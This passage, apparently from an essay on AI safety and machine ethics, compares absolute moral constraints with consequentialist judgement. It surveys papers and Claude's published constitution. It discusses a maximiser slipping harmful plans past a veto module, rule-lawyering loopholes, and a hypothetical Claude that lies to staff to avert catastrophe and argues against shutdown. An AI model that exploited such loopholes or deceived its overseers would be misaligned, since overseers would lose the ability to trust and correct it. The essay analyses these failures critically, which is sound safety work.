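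The rounding rule has an odd result, which Barrington accepts. Ronnie is pointing a revolver at Amber, and one of its 100 chambers is loaded. If the loaded chamber is in place, pulling the trigger will kill her, but not pulling it will let many other people die. If an empty chamber is in place, pulling the trigger will only frighten her. If Ronnie knows which chamber is in place, he should not pull the trigger in either case. If he doesn't know, the 1 per cent risk of killing Amber rounds to zero, and he should pull the trigger for the chance of saving many people.

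This violates the sure-thing principle, under which, if an agent should do something whatever the answer to an uncertain question, it should do it without knowing the answer. Critics argue that agents who break such principles end up with worse outcomes than they could have had. Barrington replies that an absolutist does not judge acts by outcomes alone.

Developers could train an AI to avoid unacceptable risks by punishing it for taking them, even when the risks turn out well. If it prescribed a headache pill that had a 50 per cent chance of killing the patient, they would punish it even if the patient recovered. Another design has one module that maximises reward and a second that can veto the first module's proposals.

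The veto has to withstand a search for its weaknesses. Suppose it misses one harmful plan in 1,000, and the maximiser considers 10,000 harmful plans that score higher than anything harmless. About ten will get past the veto, and the maximiser will choose one of them. Barrington acknowledges that systems will look for loopholes. An AI forbidden to kill might, for example, make people so miserable that they kill themselves.

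### Doubts about deontological machines

A constraint against killing is only one part of deontology, and training an AI to follow a whole deontological theory might make it more dangerous. In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, D'Alessandro (2024) argues that an AI can be moral without being safe, and vice versa. He thinks an advanced AI that followed a standard version of deontology need not be especially safe, even though the theory's popularity and emphasis on avoiding harm make it look promising.

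Some deontologists think that avoiding harm is much more important than providing benefits, and others think that nobody may impose serious risks on people without their consent. D'Alessandro argues that both views can lead to antinatalism, the view that having children is wrong, because everyone who lives will suffer some harm and nobody can consent to being born. A powerful AI that reached this conclusion might be able to stop people from having children. D'Alessandro also considers theories that do not add up harms to different people, and finds no useful safety features in them. An AI that followed such a theory might not count a risk to a billion people as worse than the same risk to one person.

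This criticism only partly applies to Barrington's proposal, which selects constraints for safety, whether or not they belong to a true moral theory. D'Alessandro's companion post, *Safe AI and moral AI*, also gives priority to avoiding large-scale harm when safety and morality conflict. However, a separate constraint against killing would not stop an AI from preventing births, so the AI's makers would have to foresee that danger too.

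A commenter on one of D'Alessandro's posts worried that powerful AI would treat its rules the way a clever lawyer treats a contract. D'Alessandro agreed, and added that the wording of a rule does not by itself determine how a deontological agent will act. Two AIs with the same rule against harming people could behave very differently if only one of them counted preventing births as harm.

### Experiments with ethical theories

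In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (June 2026) trained a small language model on different ethical theories. They started with a version of Mistral 7B that tried to help with almost any request, and wrote four constitutions based on consequentialism, deontology, virtue ethics and the idea that an AI should be subordinate to humans. A larger model used each constitution to criticise and rewrite harmful answers, and the small model learned from 500 of these rewritten answers and 500 ordinary helpful ones.

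The researchers trained some versions on a broad range of harmful requests, and others only on requests about harassment or only on requests about illegal acts. They then tested each version on 240 harmful requests of many kinds and asked whether it agreed with statements typical of various moral views.

| Constitution | Harmful answers, broad training | Harmful answers, harassment only | Harmful answers, illegal acts only | Agrees with utilitarian statements (broad) | Agrees with deontological statements (broad) |
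|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtue ethics | 4.4% | 22.0% | 9.5% | 59% | 69% |
| Deontology | 6.3% | 22.8% | 10.2% | 16% | 63% |
| Consequentialism | 7.8% | 18.5% | 13.3% | 82% | 13% |
| Subordination | 15.8% | 35.8% | 19.4% | 25% | 30% |

The original model gave harmful answers 92.1 per cent of the time. Every constitution greatly reduced that rate, even in versions trained on only one kind of harmful request. The consequentialist and deontological models were about equally safe after broad training, but the consequentialist model was the safest after training on harassment alone.

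The models also learned the theories behind their answers. Training on consequentialist refusals of harmful requests raised agreement with utilitarian statements from 61 to 82 per cent and cut agreement with deontological statements from 63 to 13 per cent. The subordinate model was the least safe, and after broad training it often hedged when asked about its moral views.

These results suggest that teaching a model consequentialist reasons does not make it unsafe in ordinary use. But Del Pinal and colleagues note that all reasonable moral theories give much the same answers to ordinary requests. The experiment did not test whether a consequentialist model would deceive someone to prevent a disaster, and a model that agrees with utilitarian statements is not necessarily a maximiser.

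*Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, September 2026) puts the theories into conflict using 1,000 simulated rescues on a grid with five victims and several hazard zones. A user assigned the agent one victim to save before a deadline, but the agent could pick up others along the way. Entering a hazard zone broke a rule and, in one version of the simulation, also took extra time.

A utilitarian agent picked up extra victims when its calculation favoured doing so, and was willing to break the hazard rule. A deontic agent kept the rule and pursued only the assigned victim. A mixed agent kept the rule but took opportunities to save others. A "dutiful" agent also kept the rule, but saved others only if it could still save the assigned victim in time. An "amoral" agent pursued the assigned victim and ignored the rule and everyone else.

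When hazards added extra time, the deontic and dutiful agents each saved the assigned victim in about 81 per cent of the runs, and the amoral agent did so in 73 per cent. The utilitarian agent saved the assigned victim least often. The dutiful agent also saved the most people overall, so in this case keeping a commitment did not reduce the number of people saved.

However, the utilitarian agent was naive. It gained 50 points for picking up a victim, lost one for each unit of time, and lost 100 for a death. But its calculation ended at the pickup, so it could gain about 45 points from a detour without accounting for the assigned victim, who would die later as a result. A utilitarian agent that looked further ahead could have reasoned as the dutiful agent did. The simulation therefore supports rules only for agents that calculate badly.

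When Muñoz-Avila and colleagues stopped hazards from slowing the agents down, the amoral agent saved the assigned victim every time, while the deontic and dutiful agents stayed at about 81 per cent. The rule had helped because hazards caused delays, and without those delays it led to deaths. The dutiful agent still saved more people on average than the mixed one (1.54 against 1.36).

Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, suggest adjusting the balance between ethical theories to suit the situation. In their example, a small firefighting robot in a blockaded country can save either an unconscious patient or a store of insulin that many diabetics may need. With little time to think, it predicts that the blockade will last and chooses the insulin. A more thorough analysis would have shown that the blockade would probably end soon. They would therefore give consequentialist assessments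 less weight when a robot has little computing power or knows little about later effects. They would also give rules less weight in situations the rule-makers did not foresee, so an unprecedented disaster is a reason to give both less weight.

Their method can also pick an option that ranks lower under every theory. Suppose the insulin scores 10 under utilitarianism and 1 under deontology, while the patient scores 8 and 0. If utilitarianism gets a weight of 0.1 for the insulin but 0.5 for the patient, and deontology gets the rest, the totals are 1.9 for the insulin and 4 for the patient, so the robot saves the patient. Szabo and Modgil argue that this is not a defect, because the insulin's high score came from an unreliable calculation.

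### Judgement and fixed prohibitions in Claude's constitution

Anthropic already combines judgement with fixed rules in its models. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) wrote the version of Claude's constitution that the company published in January 2026. Several Claude models contributed to it, as did Holden Karnofsky, who had earlier warned against maximising the good.

For most decisions, Anthropic wants Claude to understand its situation well enough to work out any rule the company might have written, and to find the best action where such rules would fail. In a post announcing Claude's constitution, Anthropic explained that people can apply fixed rules badly in unforeseen situations or follow them too rigidly. But it keeps a few "hard constraints" for very high-stakes behaviour, because fixed rules make a model more predictable, transparent and testable. Semafor's *Anthropic vows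 to protect humanity with AI ‘constitution’* (2026) reports that one of them forbids Claude to "kill or disempower" humanity.

Anthropic's main reason for putting safety and these hard constraints first is that its attempt to instil good values in Claude may not succeed, as it explains in a passage thezvi quotes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*. Yudkowsky and Barrington defend their rules in much the same way.

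Askell and colleagues also address risk. Their constraints limit what Claude itself may do and do not give it a goal to promote, so it can always comply by refusing. Claude is meant to keep to them even when an argument for breaking one seems compelling. The constraints apply when Claude knows that an act would break one or thinks this quite likely, and they leave smaller risks to its judgement. They therefore don't require Claude to estimate one-in-a-million chances, but its wider judgement may still depend on such estimates.

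Deception shows why some people want more fixed rules. A commenter on the forum post *Claude's new constitution* imagines staff catching Claude in a lie. Claude explains that it lied because their plans were increasing the risk of a catastrophe and it saw no hope of persuading them in time. Some of the staff believe it, so the company cannot agree that anything has gone wrong. If Anthropic had trained Claude to obey, everyone could see that it had broken a rule. This is the case of the official who lies to prevent a disaster, with an AI in the official's place. Yudkowsky's shutdown rule would also stop the AI from arguing its way out of being shut down.

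Rules are easier to test than judgement, but tests can't rule out rare failures. If a model keeps a rule in all of 10,000 independent tests, its makers can be 95 per cent confident that it breaks the rule less than about three times in 10,000. At that upper limit, it would break the rule about 300,000 times in a billion conversations. The estimate assumes that the tests resemble real use, which is doubtful for emergencies that have never happened.

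People outside Anthropic have less evidence to work with. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany credits the constitution with openness about its priorities but notes that it gives little detail about how Anthropic uses it in training. Outsiders can learn what the company intends from a published prohibition, but they still have to judge how reliably the model follows it.

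### Trust in AI advisers

People seem to distrust utilitarian machines as well as utilitarian people. In *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian and distrust utilitarian moral advisors*, Myers and Everett (2025) compared reactions to moral advice from humans and AI in four studies. Participants trusted the AI advisers less, and they were especially wary of advisers, human or AI, who gave utilitarian advice. They also expected AI to be more utilitarian than people. Even when they agreed with an AI's decision, they expected to disagree with it in future more than with a human adviser.

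The participants doubted an AI that had just given an answer they liked, much as Ann doubted Ben in the trust game, where the promises he had kept were little evidence that he would keep the next one. But these studies measured what people expect of AI advisers, not how the advisers behave, so they do not show whether a utilitarian AI would be less reliable than a human or a rule-following AI.
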